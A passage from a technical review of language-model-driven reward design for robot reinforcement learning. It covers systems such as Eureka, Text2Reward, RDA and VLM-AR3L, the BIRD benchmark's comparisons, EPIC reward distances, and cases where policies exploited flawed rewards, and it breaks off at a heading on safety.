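Wei and colleagues conclude that the observation function and the new reward achieve more together than separately. The table gives only limited support for this. In four of the five rows with complete data, the observation function alone did exactly as well as the full system. Only QMIX on the first game shows a benefit from combining them. The largest improvement, from 23% to 83%, has no observation-only figure.

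In the printed prompt, the observation function also receives the observations of all agents at once. Agents using such a function would have to share their observations at every step. In the guiding game, the function could directly give an agent the information its partner was supposed to communicate, which would make the task much easier.

### Letting the model define the whole problem

Observations and rewards only partly define a learning problem. *Agent^2* (2025) groups LESR with work that automates the formal model of a task, including the actions available to the agent. *A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, 2025) goes further and starts from an informal description of the task. Its language models write the formal problem and the environment's code, and the system then trains a policy in that environment. In the paper's tests, this produced working policies more often than a single language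 model did.

Having the model write the simulation as well as the reward removes the need for an existing simulator, but it also removes an independent check. LEARN-Opt loses such a check too, because the model writes its fitness function. If the model is wrong about how objects move, the same error can appear in both the simulation and the reward without lowering the success rate. Je-Gal and colleagues therefore divide the work into stages that can be checked separately, and in a case study they confirmed that the generated environment preserved the original task's optimal solution.

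## Using videos and human comments to revise rewards

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid robot that should deliver a package by walking to a box with 80 cm sides, standing behind it and pushing it to a target. The success test only checks whether the centre of the box is within 10 cm of the target, measured horizontally, and the episode ends as soon as it is. A robot can therefore pass by throwing the box as well as by pushing it gently. Because the test ignores height, the thrown box doesn't have to land.

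Both policies can have a success rate of 100%, so a search that uses only this number cannot distinguish between them. Eureka's record of the separate reward terms would reveal throwing only if the language model had already written a term that measures it. When Lee and colleagues ran Eureka on this task, its reward taught the humanoid to throw the package, which weighs only about 2.6 kg.

### Comments from someone who watches the robot

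Text2Reward, the system that describes environments as Python classes, can use a person's comments to correct such behavior. After a training run, the person watches videos of the policy and describes what the robot does and what it should do instead. GPT-4 receives these comments with the previous code and rewrites the reward.

Xie and colleagues tested this on a task in which an arm must place one cube on another and let go. The first reward gave up to 1 for having the hand near the cube, 1 for gripping it, up to 1 for bringing it close to its place on the stack, and 5 for success. An arm that held the cube in place earned almost 3 per step, and opening the gripper reduced that by about 2 until the released cube counted as still. The trained arm stacked the cube but never let go.

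The first comment pointed this out, and GPT-4 added a bonus of 3 for letting go of a correctly placed cube and a penalty of 3 for holding on. The arm then succeeded some of the time. After a second comment, GPT-4 added more terms, including one that checks how far the gripper is open. In this final version, the bonus for letting go is inside a branch that runs only while the gripper holds the cube, so the arm can never receive it and only the penalty has any effect.

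The comments still raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started from a worked example. Rewards written without an example improved less, so comments seem to help most when the first reward is already close to correct. Each result comes from only three reward programs.

Comments can also clarify what an instruction means. When GPT-4 was told to make the four-legged Ant robot lie down, it wrote a reward that left the robot lying the opposite way up from what the user wanted. The user replied that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up". The two phrases literally describe the same pose, but the next policy did what the user wanted.

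Xie and colleagues intended this method for people who know nothing about programming or reinforcement learning, but in the experiments they wrote the comments themselves. Their second comment on the stacking task asked for a "denser reward", a request only a specialist would make. The method also needs someone to watch videos after every training run, which is manageable for one reward at a time but not for a search as large as Eureka's.

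### Scoring a video one subtask at a time

The Reward Design Agent (RDA), the system that Lee and colleagues developed, gives the job of watching to a vision-language model. GPT-5 writes the rewards, analyzes the recordings and revises the code:

```
split the instruction into subtasks
write 4 or 8 reward programs
repeat 5 times:
    train a policy on each program
    record 3 episodes of each policy
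    score every subtask in every recording: 0, 0.5 or 1
    winner = the program with the highest average score
    revise at most one subtask
    write new programs from the winner and its diagnosis
return the best program from any round
```

A simple task has about five subtasks and a complex one about ten. For each recording, GPT-5 receives images of the robot and the value of every reward term at each recorded step. For every subtask, it describes what the robot does, looks for unintended strategies such as crawling instead of walking, gives a score and suggests a cause for any failure. GPT-5 can therefore connect what the images show to a particular reward term in the code.

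RDA chooses between rewards by average subtask score, so it doesn't need a fitness function for that choice. It still depends on the benchmark's success test, which the reward programs use to give a large bonus at the end. All subtasks count equally in the average, so a policy that does six of seven subtasks well but never completes the task can score higher than one that completes it in the wrong way.

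### From leaning on the box to pushing it by hand

For the package task, GPT-5 wrote seven subtasks, from standing upright to stopping the box at the target. The third was to place both hands on the rear face of the box, but one of the first policies crouched and pushed the box with its upper body. GPT-5 gave full marks for walking behind the box and for facing the target, and 0.5 for each of the other five subtasks, for an average score of 0.64. It wrote that the hand-contact term was only 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40, and that the rewards for moving the box had outweighed the reward for using the hands.

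GPT-5 then rewrote the third subtask to require both palms on the box throughout the push, and changed the code to match. The old contact reward averaged the scores of the two hands. The new code also takes the lower of the two scores,

c = min(c_left, c_right),

and multiplies the rewards for forward motion and for progress towards the target by c. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0, the average is 0.4 but c is 0, so the robot gets no reward for moving the box. It can't make up for a missing hand by pushing harder with its torso.

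The variable `bilateral_contact` measures how close each hand is to the centre of the box's rear face, not whether it touches the box. GPT-5 used distance because the environment description lists hand positions but no contact forces. A hand's score is e^(−5d), where d is its distance from the centre, times a factor that is close to 1 when the hand is behind the box. A hand that hovers 5 cm behind the centre scores about 0.77, while a palm pressed flat against the box 20 cm to one side scores 0.36. Rewarding closeness to one point is usually enough to stop the robot from leaning on the box, but it is not what the revised subtask describes.

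The package policy reached a 100% success rate within the first two rounds. A search guided by success alone would have had nothing left to improve. RDA continued, and the policy's alignment, a rating of how well its behavior follows the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68 by the end. Eureka's final policy had an alignment of 0.28.

Visual analysis also helped with a task that earlier rewards had failed to teach at all, plugging a charger into a socket. The arm carried the charger to the socket and then hovered in front of it, because it already received most of the available reward there. GPT-5 changed the subtask to require gentle contact with the opening and added a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre. Moving the charger from 10 mm to 5 mm away raises the distance term in the printed first reward by about 0.17, and the new term by up to 0.48. (The printed explanation describes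 different changes from the printed code, so the two probably belong to different candidates.)

### How much the videos helped

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four tasks from HumanoidBench, which uses a humanoid with two hands. They ran Eureka with the same language model, instructions and amount of training.

| Source of the reward | ManiSkill, alignment | ManiSkill, success | HumanoidBench, alignment | HumanoidBench, success |
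|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Experts' dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The two systems perform similarly on ManiSkill, where most tasks are short and there are few strange ways to finish them, though only RDA solved the charger task. On HumanoidBench, RDA had much better alignment but slightly lower success, and Lee and colleagues say in the journal version that their main claim is about alignment. The project page, *RDA*, describes RDA as the only method to solve package delivery, which is true only if throwing the package is not counted as a solution.

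To find out which part of RDA mattered, the RDA paper added its parts to Eureka one at a time. The figures are averages across the charger and package tasks over three runs.

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| + training continues from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| + analysis of recordings | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| + subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

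Analyzing the recordings accounts for nearly all of the gain in alignment. Subtasks mainly helped with the charger, where they may have made it easier to see which step was failing. But the third row doesn't isolate the effect of the images, because the analysis also gives GPT-5 the reward terms step by step, whereas Eureka gets only summary statistics. If this version also selects rewards by GPT-5's scores, as the full system does, the selection rule changed too. Running the same analysis without images would show how much the images helped.

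### One model guides the search and another grades it

The alignment figures come from GPT-4.1, which rated five videos of each policy, four times per video, from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (fully correct). With three policies per task, there are 60 ratings per task, but they are far from independent because many are of the same video or policy.

To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues chose a different model for grading from the one that guides the search. This prevents GPT-5 from grading its own work, but both models come from OpenAI and may misread the same scenes. If both mistake a hand near the box for a hand on the box, the search will favor policies that hover, and the grader will score them highly. RDA also has an advantage on this measure because it selects policies using a model's assessment of how well they follow the instruction. Eureka has a similar advantage on success rates,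 which it uses to select policies. Human ratings would be a more independent test, but the paper doesn't include any.

The scale is also unclear. Lee and colleagues say they divide the average rating by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but they report an alignment of 0.08 for the experts' reward on the package task. If they did divide by 5, RDA's 0.70 on HumanoidBench is an average rating of 3.5, between "partially correct" and "mostly correct", and Eureka's 0.47 is about 2.4. The difference is large enough to be interesting on either scale, but RDA's humanoid still makes noticeable mistakes.

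Lee and colleagues acknowledge three limits. First, the search requires a lot of computation, taking 20 to 40 GPU hours for a ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 for a HumanoidBench task. Using fewer candidates saves time but hurts the results. On the charger and package tasks, the average success rate was 0.20 with one candidate per round and 1.00 with eight. Second, the vision-language model can process only a limited number of images and misses fine details. Third, rewards for different subtasks can conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it, and better video analysis would not remove this conflict.

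### Choosing between racing drivers without a fitness function

Some goals don't have even a crude success test. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that wins races, obeys the rules and shows good sportsmanship. (The first author, Michel Ma, is not the Ma who led Eureka.) They compared their agents with GT Sophy, a superhuman driver with a reward function that experts had refined over a long time.

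In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten rewards and the system trains agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compares every pair of agents. It watches up to three minutes of driving at ten frames per second, in 15-second clips, and receives the game's data for each frame. For each pair of clips, it describes and compares the two drivers. A language model reads all the descriptions for that pair of agents and must name the better one, with no ties allowed. The ten verdicts are used to rank the agents, and a person writes comments on the winner for the next round.

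Earlier verdicts also help to decide which five of the ten rewards are worth training on. If a new reward agrees with P of n stored verdicts about which drive was better, its score is

σ = (2P − n) / n,

so agreeing with 20 of 30 gives 0.33 and agreeing with half gives 0. This resembles CARD's check that successful runs score higher than failed ones, except that the model's preferences replace the success test. The filter probably contributed little here. In a separate test, it predicted the better agent clearly more often than chance only with about 100 stored verdicts, and a search had collected only 30 by its last round.

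Ma and colleagues ran ten searches with each of three versions of the system. In the test races, the agent started last of 20 cars. The researchers disqualified agents that spent more time off the track or in contact with other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Not disqualified | Better average place than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
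| One agent per round, human comments (as in Text2Reward) | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, comments by a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Letting a model choose among five agents gave better results than training only one, without adding work for the human commenter. Replacing the commenter with a model was much less successful. The prompt for the model-written comments in Gran Turismo forbade opinions on whether the driving was good or bad, so the next round received a neutral description instead of advice. This may explain why the results differ from those for RDA, in which GPT-5 diagnosed the failures.

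GPT-4.1's choices matched people's fairly well. Ten people who knew the game judged pairs of drives from the same experiments and agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. GPT-4.1's choices matched theirs 74.1% of the time when it had both video and game data, 71.5% with only the data, and 63.0% with only video, which was all the people had. Most of the model's useful information therefore came from numbers, which makes it more likely that the step-by-step reward values also contributed to RDA's gains.

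The system can handle goals that are awkward to express as a fitness function. Ma and colleagues asked for an agent that races in reverse and another that drifts as much as possible, and one search was enough for each. They judged these agents by watching them and don't claim that the driving is optimal. A search takes a lot of equipment time even with only five agents per round. Training an agent like GT Sophy takes about ten days on an A100 processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each candidate gets a fifth of that training, so the 20 candidates in one search use about 40 days of this equipment.

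### When the model's judgment is the reward

In all of these systems, the vision-language model evaluates finished policies, and the policies still learn from rewards written as code. A model can also supply the reward directly. The simplest way uses CLIP, a model that converts images and sentences to vectors in the same space, and rewards the agent for images whose vectors are close to the vector of a goal description. Another way is to collect a model's preferences between pairs of images and train a smaller network on them, as Klissarov and colleagues did with PaliGemma.

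Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, train two networks on such preferences. One gives a score a(s) to a single image. The other compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier and returns c = 1 for progress, −1 for a step backwards and 0 if it is unsure. To avoid rewarding noise, c is 0 unless the network reaches the same verdict with the two images in reverse order. The reward is

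r = 0.5 a(sₜ) + 0.5 c(sₜ, sₜ₋₁₆).

Comparing two moments matters when no single state is best. In one test, the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. If it is rewarded with a score for each position, it should stop at the highest-scoring one. Rewarding changes in the score doesn't help, because the increases and decreases cancel over a full lap, just as they do for Ng, Harada and Russell's potentials. A network that compares two moments can reward every clockwise step. But this removes the protection potentials offer, so an agent could gain reward by moving back and forth if the network detected progress more reliably than its reversal.

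Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the preferences and tested VLM-AR3L on ten tasks. On six of them, including balancing a pole and opening a drawer, it reached a 100% success rate, as did an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, which scores only single images. The other four were tasks in Minecraft:

| Task | Hand-written dense reward | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting a spider | 99% | 53% | 85% |
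| Milking a cow | 38% | 50% | 95% |
| Shearing a sheep | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Hunting a cow | 58% | 29% | 52% |

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each of three training runs, with only five test episodes per checkpoint, so they somewhat overstate performance and the small differences mean little. The milking result is more convincing, although the hand-written reward only rewarded the agent for getting closer to the cow and collecting the milk, and a better-designed one might have narrowed the gap.

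Calls to the model are the slow part of these methods. Phi-3.5, a small open model, takes 0.38 seconds per comparison on one graphics card, so asking it about every step of a million-step training run would take more than four days. VLM-AR3L requests only 50 comparisons per 1,000 steps, and its networks handle the remaining steps. At this rate, training one ManiSkill policy for the 50 million steps that RDA uses would require 2.5 million comparisons, whereas RDA's whole search analyzes 60 recordings. However, RDA trains 20 policies in that search, while VLM-AR3L trains only one. A visual reward also slows training because the simulator has to produce images throughout, while reward code needs only the state.

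Code is more precise wherever the simulator records the relevant quantity. For example, the charger has to be within 5 mm of its final position, and a program can read that distance directly. Gemini's preferences were correct for between 70% and 91% of image pairs, depending on the task, and some of the open models did no better than guessing on most tasks. Training a network on many preferences averages out some random errors, and in tests with Phi-3.5 this worked better than using the model's answers directly as rewards. But it can't remove consistent errors, such as CLIP's on the drawer task, where it preferred the wrong image in 93% of pairs.

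A visual reward is also harder to correct. GPT-5 fixed the package reward by taking a minimum and multiplying two terms by it, but a learned reward has no such line of code to edit. If it scores leaning on the box highly, the designer has to reword the goal or find a better model to judge the images, then collect new preferences and retrain both the reward and the policy.

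## How the methods compare, and whether high scores mean intended behavior

Nearly every system described so far beat Eureka in its own paper. These results can't be used to rank the systems, because Eureka's scores vary from paper to paper. On tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator, Eureka's average human-normalized score was 1.46 in Chang and colleagues' tests and 2.14 in Liu and colleagues' tests.

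### Why results from separate papers cannot be ranked

Part of this variation comes from the choice of language model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o, Eureka's average more than tripled, a bigger change than most gaps between methods. The name "Eureka" can also refer to different programs. Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with NVIDIA's version of Eureka for the newer simulator Isaac Lab, because the original used Isaac Gym, which was out of date. The number of attempts differs too. Liu and colleagues ran MLREF's whole search three times per task and kept the best reward, which is an advantage unless the competing methods also had three attempts.

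Even within one paper, comparing two complete methods doesn't show which part made the difference. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compares rewards written in a single call with rewards that the model revised up to three times. The prompts for the two methods also contained different advice, so the paper warns that the gap between them does not measure the benefit of revision. The paper measures that benefit in a separate test with identical advice.

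### Fourteen methods in one program

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) removes many of these differences. Researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic built BIRD, the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design, which splits the design loop into more than 300 settings. A short settings file describes each of 14 published methods. Eureka and RDA, for example, both continue from the candidate with the highest score, so they share the code that picks it, including how it breaks ties.

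The main experiment compares six of the methods: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\*, CARD and RDA. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function. Each search except CARD's had five rounds of eight candidates and trained one policy per candidate, or 40 in total. CARD trained only four policies because it writes one reward function per round. Within each suite of tasks, every method used the same learning algorithm and the same number of training steps per policy, usually one million.

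Two of the four suites matter most below. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot arm that helps a patient, for instance by scratching an itch or brushing teeth. *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides the humanoid tasks, and BIRD uses two of them, walking and crawling.

| Suite | Tasks | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10 | Share of trials that reach the goal |
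| MuJoCo | 5 | A physical quantity, such as distance covered or time balanced |
| Assistax | 4 | Share of steps with the tool on target and a condition on contact force met |
| HumanoidBench | 2 | Forward speed as a share of 1 m/s (for crawling, times the share of steps in the tunnel) |

Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and R\* select candidate reward functions by task success on Meta-World and by the reference reward on the other suites. These four methods never show the language model the reference reward's code, but they use that reward's totals to decide which candidates to keep. RDA selects candidates using only the ratings from its vision-language model.

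Equal budgets meant that several methods ran with settings their designers hadn't chosen. RF-Agent was cut from 11 rounds to five, and Eureka and REvolve from 16 candidates per round to eight. REvolve normally divides its rewards among 13 groups, called islands, but here it used three. RDA's candidates increased from four to eight.

### REvolve first, the rest close together

REvolve had the best results on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. No other method consistently outperformed another by more than the uncertainty in the results. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than one might expect given that it used a tenth of the training steps.

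Gao and colleagues had reported in their own paper that RF-Agent performed well ahead of REvolve. The shorter search may have hurt RF-Agent, because its tree can't branch much in five rounds. The language model may also matter, because RF-Agent's lead was largest with a weak model and Claude Opus 5 is a strong one.

The researchers did not vary the model, so the ranking could change with another one. It could also change with another learning algorithm, since a reward that works with one may fail with another. On Meta-World and MuJoCo, they deliberately used a modest algorithm because a stronger one solves several Meta-World tasks with almost any sensible reward. All 21 tasks involve robot control, so the ranking may not apply to games or web tasks.

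### Four design choices that helped

The researchers also tested 30 design choices one at a time, switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied and measuring the change in score on nine tasks. Four of the choices clearly improved scores.

The first choice was to evaluate each policy at the point in training where it collected the most reward under its own reward function. Policies often get worse late in training, and this rule recovers the better version without using the benchmark score. Summarizing the feedback and including four turns of earlier conversation in the prompt also helped. The last choice was to rank candidates by task success, which unsurprisingly helped because the search then selects by nearly the same measure used to compare the methods.

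With 95% confidence intervals, if all 30 changes were useless, about one would still look clearly helpful by chance, so most of the four improvements are probably real. Some of the other 26 changes may help only on certain tasks, because the effects varied a good deal between tasks.

Including the environment's source code did not clearly help. REvolve, which gives the model a Python abstraction instead, still came first. Claude Opus 5 may also have seen the code during training, since all four suites are public.

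Feedback on each term of the reward made no clear difference either, although it had helped Eureka in Ma and colleagues' tests. There, it helped most on tasks with many variables, whereas BIRD's nine test tasks are comparatively simple. Neither a population of 16 rewards nor a division into islands clearly helped the other methods. Both are central to REvolve, so the reason for its lead remains unclear.

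### More candidates or more rounds

A search limited to 80 candidates could write them all at once, or write one and revise it 79 times. The researchers tested several such arrangements with Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks.

Among the first 16 candidates, how they were split into rounds made no difference on seven tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg and moving an object to a target), a single round of 16 did worst, so feedback from training helped. Pushing an object showed a slight trend the other way, but it was within the variation between searches.

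The benefit of feedback disappeared when a single round had all 80 candidates. That round scored 0.01 higher on average than five rounds of 16 (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.02). If one first attempt in 20 works, a batch of 16 has a 56% chance of containing a good reward, while a batch of 80 has a 98% chance. This explanation would also fit Ma and colleagues' earlier result that two rounds of 16 beat one round of 32. Shrinking the rounds from 40 candidates to five, or growing them from five to 40, changed average success by at most 0.03.

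A single large round has the practical advantage that all 80 policies can train at the same time. But someone still has to pick the best one, and in this test that was done with the benchmark's own success measure.

### The recipes ERA-U and ERA-S

To see how far simple changes could go, the researchers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. They stopped when one of them beat RDA's success rate by 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32). This recipe, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA:

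- The model describes the idea behind a reward before writing the code.
- The search evaluates each policy at its peak under its own reward.
- The judge gives repeated scores on a continuous scale.
- The judge receives numerical state values along with the images.
- A new reward replaces the current best one only if it scores higher.

ERA-S uses the same method, except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward (or, on Meta-World, by success) instead of by the judge's ratings.

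The researchers ranked the methods by comparing every search by one method with every search by another on the same task and counting the higher score as a win. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which works like a chess rating, to turn the wins into a single scale. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and this order held when the researchers excluded the tasks they had used during development. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve. ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA, but its lead over REvolve seems too small to be certain.

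Neither recipe was best on every task. Excluding one task that every method solved, ERA-S had the highest average on nine of the remaining 20 tasks and ERA-U on three. They tied on one, and older methods did best on the other seven.

The comparison with REvolve is uneven because ERA-S, ERA-U and RDA start each new policy from the best earlier one, while the other methods train every policy from scratch. By the fifth round, a policy in ERA-S may have had up to five times as much training as one in REvolve. The extra training probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because starting from an earlier policy was one of the 26 choices without a clear benefit. It is also hard to say which of the five additions mattered. Only the rule about the policy's peak was among the four choices that clearly helped, and the researchers introduced it in the same step as they raised the number of policies per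 search to 40. They present the recipes as evidence that a small search over simple choices is worthwhile, and they expect further search to find better recipes.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If each round produces better policies, the rewards might be getting closer to the one the experts wrote. Checking this requires a way to compare rewards without training on them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an error that training can fail to reveal. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A and looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome for the user.

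Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because rewards with very different numbers can have the same best policy. One may be 100 times the other, or include a shaping bonus of the safe kind that Ng, Harada and Russell described. Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore both differences. It first replaces each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

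S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random, and E averages over them. If R contains a bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first term in the brackets subtracts γΦ(s′) and the second adds Φ(s). The remaining parts of the bonus cancel because S and S′ come from the same distribution. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

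which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change a correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how much return an agent can lose by optimizing one reward when the other is the true one. This bound is loose for distances that occur in practice. It is at least 3.2 times the return from collecting a typical (root-mean-square) reward at every step when D = 0.2. It also covers only optimal policies. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) measure the loss over all pairs of policies and show that EPIC then guarantees no upper bound.

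### Better policies without the experts' reward

BIRD measured the EPIC distance between the reference reward and the best reward of each round for Eureka, RDA, CARD and the Gran Turismo method. On Meta-World, the distance was about 0.2 for the first three methods and about 0.3 for the Gran Turismo method, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. A distance of 0.2 means a correlation of 0.92, so the model's rewards were similar to the experts'. On four MuJoCo tasks, the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45.

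Over five rounds of revision on Meta-World, the average distance between the generated rewards and the experts' reference rewards rose slightly for every method. It rose significantly in ten of the 40 combinations of method and task and fell significantly in one. On MuJoCo, Eureka's and RDA's rewards moved away from the reference rewards. Only CARD's moved closer, mainly on two tasks where its first rewards had been almost unrelated to the experts'. Distance had almost no correlation with benchmark score (−0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo).

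This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the best reward depends on how a particular agent learns. The reference reward is one workable solution, and a search need not reproduce it. But the researchers sampled transitions from policies that already performed well, so the distance is a poor measure of how differently two rewards would score an untrained policy. A reward that guides the hand to the cube and one that gives nothing until the hand arrives could look almost identical in recordings of successful lifts.

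Gleave and colleagues had found that EPIC distance does predict how well training goes. Most of the rewards in BIRD were already close to the reference, which leaves less variation for the distance to explain.

### People's ratings of the policies

Two of the BIRD paper's authors watched 257 recordings of trained policies to check whether a high benchmark score means good behavior. Without knowing which method had produced each recording, they rated it for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected). The table compares completion ratings with benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For HumanoidBench, the score here is the total reference reward divided by 700, the total that counts as success.

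| Suite | Recordings | Average score | Average completion rating | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, raters judged the behavior more favorably than the scores would suggest, because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the target. The HumanoidBench robots got lower ratings than their scores would suggest, because they stayed upright and moved forward in ways the raters didn't accept as walking or crawling.

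The two raters knew the tasks well, so they may not have judged as other people would. They agreed closely on completion, with a correlation of 0.83, but less on naturalness, at 0.54. These correlations come from only 24 and 17 recordings, respectively, that both had rated. On HumanoidBench, however, the naturalness ratings hardly varied, and 70 of the 73 were the lowest possible.

### Walking rewards that don't require walking

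Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed frantically. The formulas that Sferrazza and colleagues print show why this pays. For walking, the reward at each step is

r = height × uprightness × effort × speed.

Each factor is at most 1. Height and uprightness reach 1 when the head is at least 1.65 m above the ground and the torso is nearly vertical, and speed reaches 1 at 1 m/s. The formula has no term for feet, steps or arms. The effort factor, which is meant to discourage wild movement, never falls below 0.8. A robot that stays upright at full speed while flailing with maximum effort therefore earns at least 800 over a 1,000-timestep episode, well above the success threshold of 700.

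The crawling reward adds its terms instead of multiplying them. Inside the tunnel, the robot gets up to 0.1 for low effort, 0.25 for height, 0.25 for orientation and 0.4 for speed. A robot that holds the right pose without moving can still earn close to 600 per episode, or 86% of the success mark.

To rule out that reinforcement learning had merely stumbled on odd policies, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much as the learned ones, which shows that the reference reward permits strange movement but not that it favors it. A robot that walks normally could also earn close to the maximum, but once training has found another gait that does so, the reward gives it no push toward normal walking. BIRD's own score for these tasks mainly measures forward speed, so RDA's win on HumanoidBench doesn't mean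 that its robots walk better.

### Three kilonewtons on a patient's arm

The scratching task in Assistax shows the same weakness with a more serious result. The robot should press with 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object, and move its tool at 0.1 m/s. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

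According to the formulas that Hinckeldey and colleagues print, the main parts of this reward are

r = e^(−d²/0.1) + 4 · u(v/0.1) · u(f/3), where u(x) = x e^(−x).

Here d is the distance to the itch, v is the tool's speed and f is the contact force. The second term rewards scratching and counts only within 10 cm of the itch. Because u is highest at x = 1, the robot earns 0.54 for scratching at the ideal speed and force, on top of up to 1 for being in the right place. At 3,000 newtons the scratching term is practically 0 but never negative, so the robot loses at most 0.54 for that step, less than a thousandth of what it can earn in an episode.

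Assistax also has an optional reward for the patient's preferences, which by default favors forces between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons. The search did not use this reward, and the policy scored badly on it. The exact force is uncertain because Assistax simulates rigid bodies with simple shapes, and soft tissue would probably absorb part of such a blow. The policy's observations include the contact force, so it had the information it needed to press gently.

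### A judge with twenty images

In RDA and ERA-U, a vision-language model rates each recording from 20 evenly spaced images. A HumanoidBench episode lasts 20 seconds, so the model gets one image per second, too few to follow a walking pattern. A force that lasts for one step would leave no trace in the images.

The researchers compared ratings from humans and from Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark scores. Human ratings differed from the scores by about 0.23 on average for both good and bad policies. The model's ratings were about as close for weak and middling policies, but differed by about 0.42 for the best ones. Not all of this gap is the model's error, because a judge that gives a low rating to a robot that scores well while flailing also departs from the score. But the human raters disliked the flailing too, and their ratings stayed closer to the scores. If the judge is least accurate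 for good policies, a search that relies on it will have trouble improving them further.

The model rated some recordings in which the camera angle hid the result. Nobody noticed until a person looked at them, and the researchers then recorded them again from a better angle. They also found errors in some task descriptions. They recommend giving the judge any measurement that the task depends on, such as speed, as ERA-U does by adding state values.

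### Telling the faults apart

When a robot behaves badly, the generated reward, the benchmark score, the judge or the training could be at fault, and the behavior alone doesn't show which. Comparing how the reward, the score and the judge rate the behavior narrows down the cause.

| Fault | Reward used in training | Benchmark score | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training failed | Low | Low | Low |
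| The generated reward is wrong | High | Low | Low |
| The benchmark score is wrong | High | High | Low |
| The judge lacks information | High | Low | High |
| Both the score and the judge miss the problem | High | High | High |

The arm that gripped the cube without lifting it is an example of a wrong generated reward, and the flailing humanoids are an example of a wrong benchmark score. A better search helps only with the wrong reward, because a stronger search for a high benchmark score would find more robots that flail. The Assistax recordings in which the camera couldn't show contact belong in the fourth row.

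The scratching policy probably belongs in the last row, since images don't show how hard a robot presses. Only a record of the force would have exposed it, not a comparison of verdicts. Averaging over an episode also hides a single dangerous moment, so the benchmark would need to fail any episode in which the force exceeds a safe limit.

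## Carrying the rewards over to physical robots

Every policy in BIRD's comparison ran in simulation, where a robot can press a patient's arm with 3,000 newtons without injuring anyone. A reward that works well in simulation can produce a policy that damages a physical robot or doesn't move it at all.

A policy trained in simulation can fail on a physical robot partly because simulated physics is approximate. A simulator may treat a soft ball as rigid or give the floor more grip than a real floor has, and the policy can come to depend on such details over millions of training steps. Simulated motors can follow commands that would overheat real motors or trigger their safety cut-off. A simulator also supplies an object's exact position, while a robot has to estimate it from camera images.

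Reward code that runs only in simulation can still read any variable, but the policy can use only what the robot's sensors provide, as with LIMEN's observations. For a robot hand that turns a cube in its palm, one reward described below uses the cube's position, speed and rotation, while the policy receives only the current and earlier angles of the hand's 16 joints. If training happens on the robot itself, the reward must also be computed from sensor data.

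### Putting safety into the prompt

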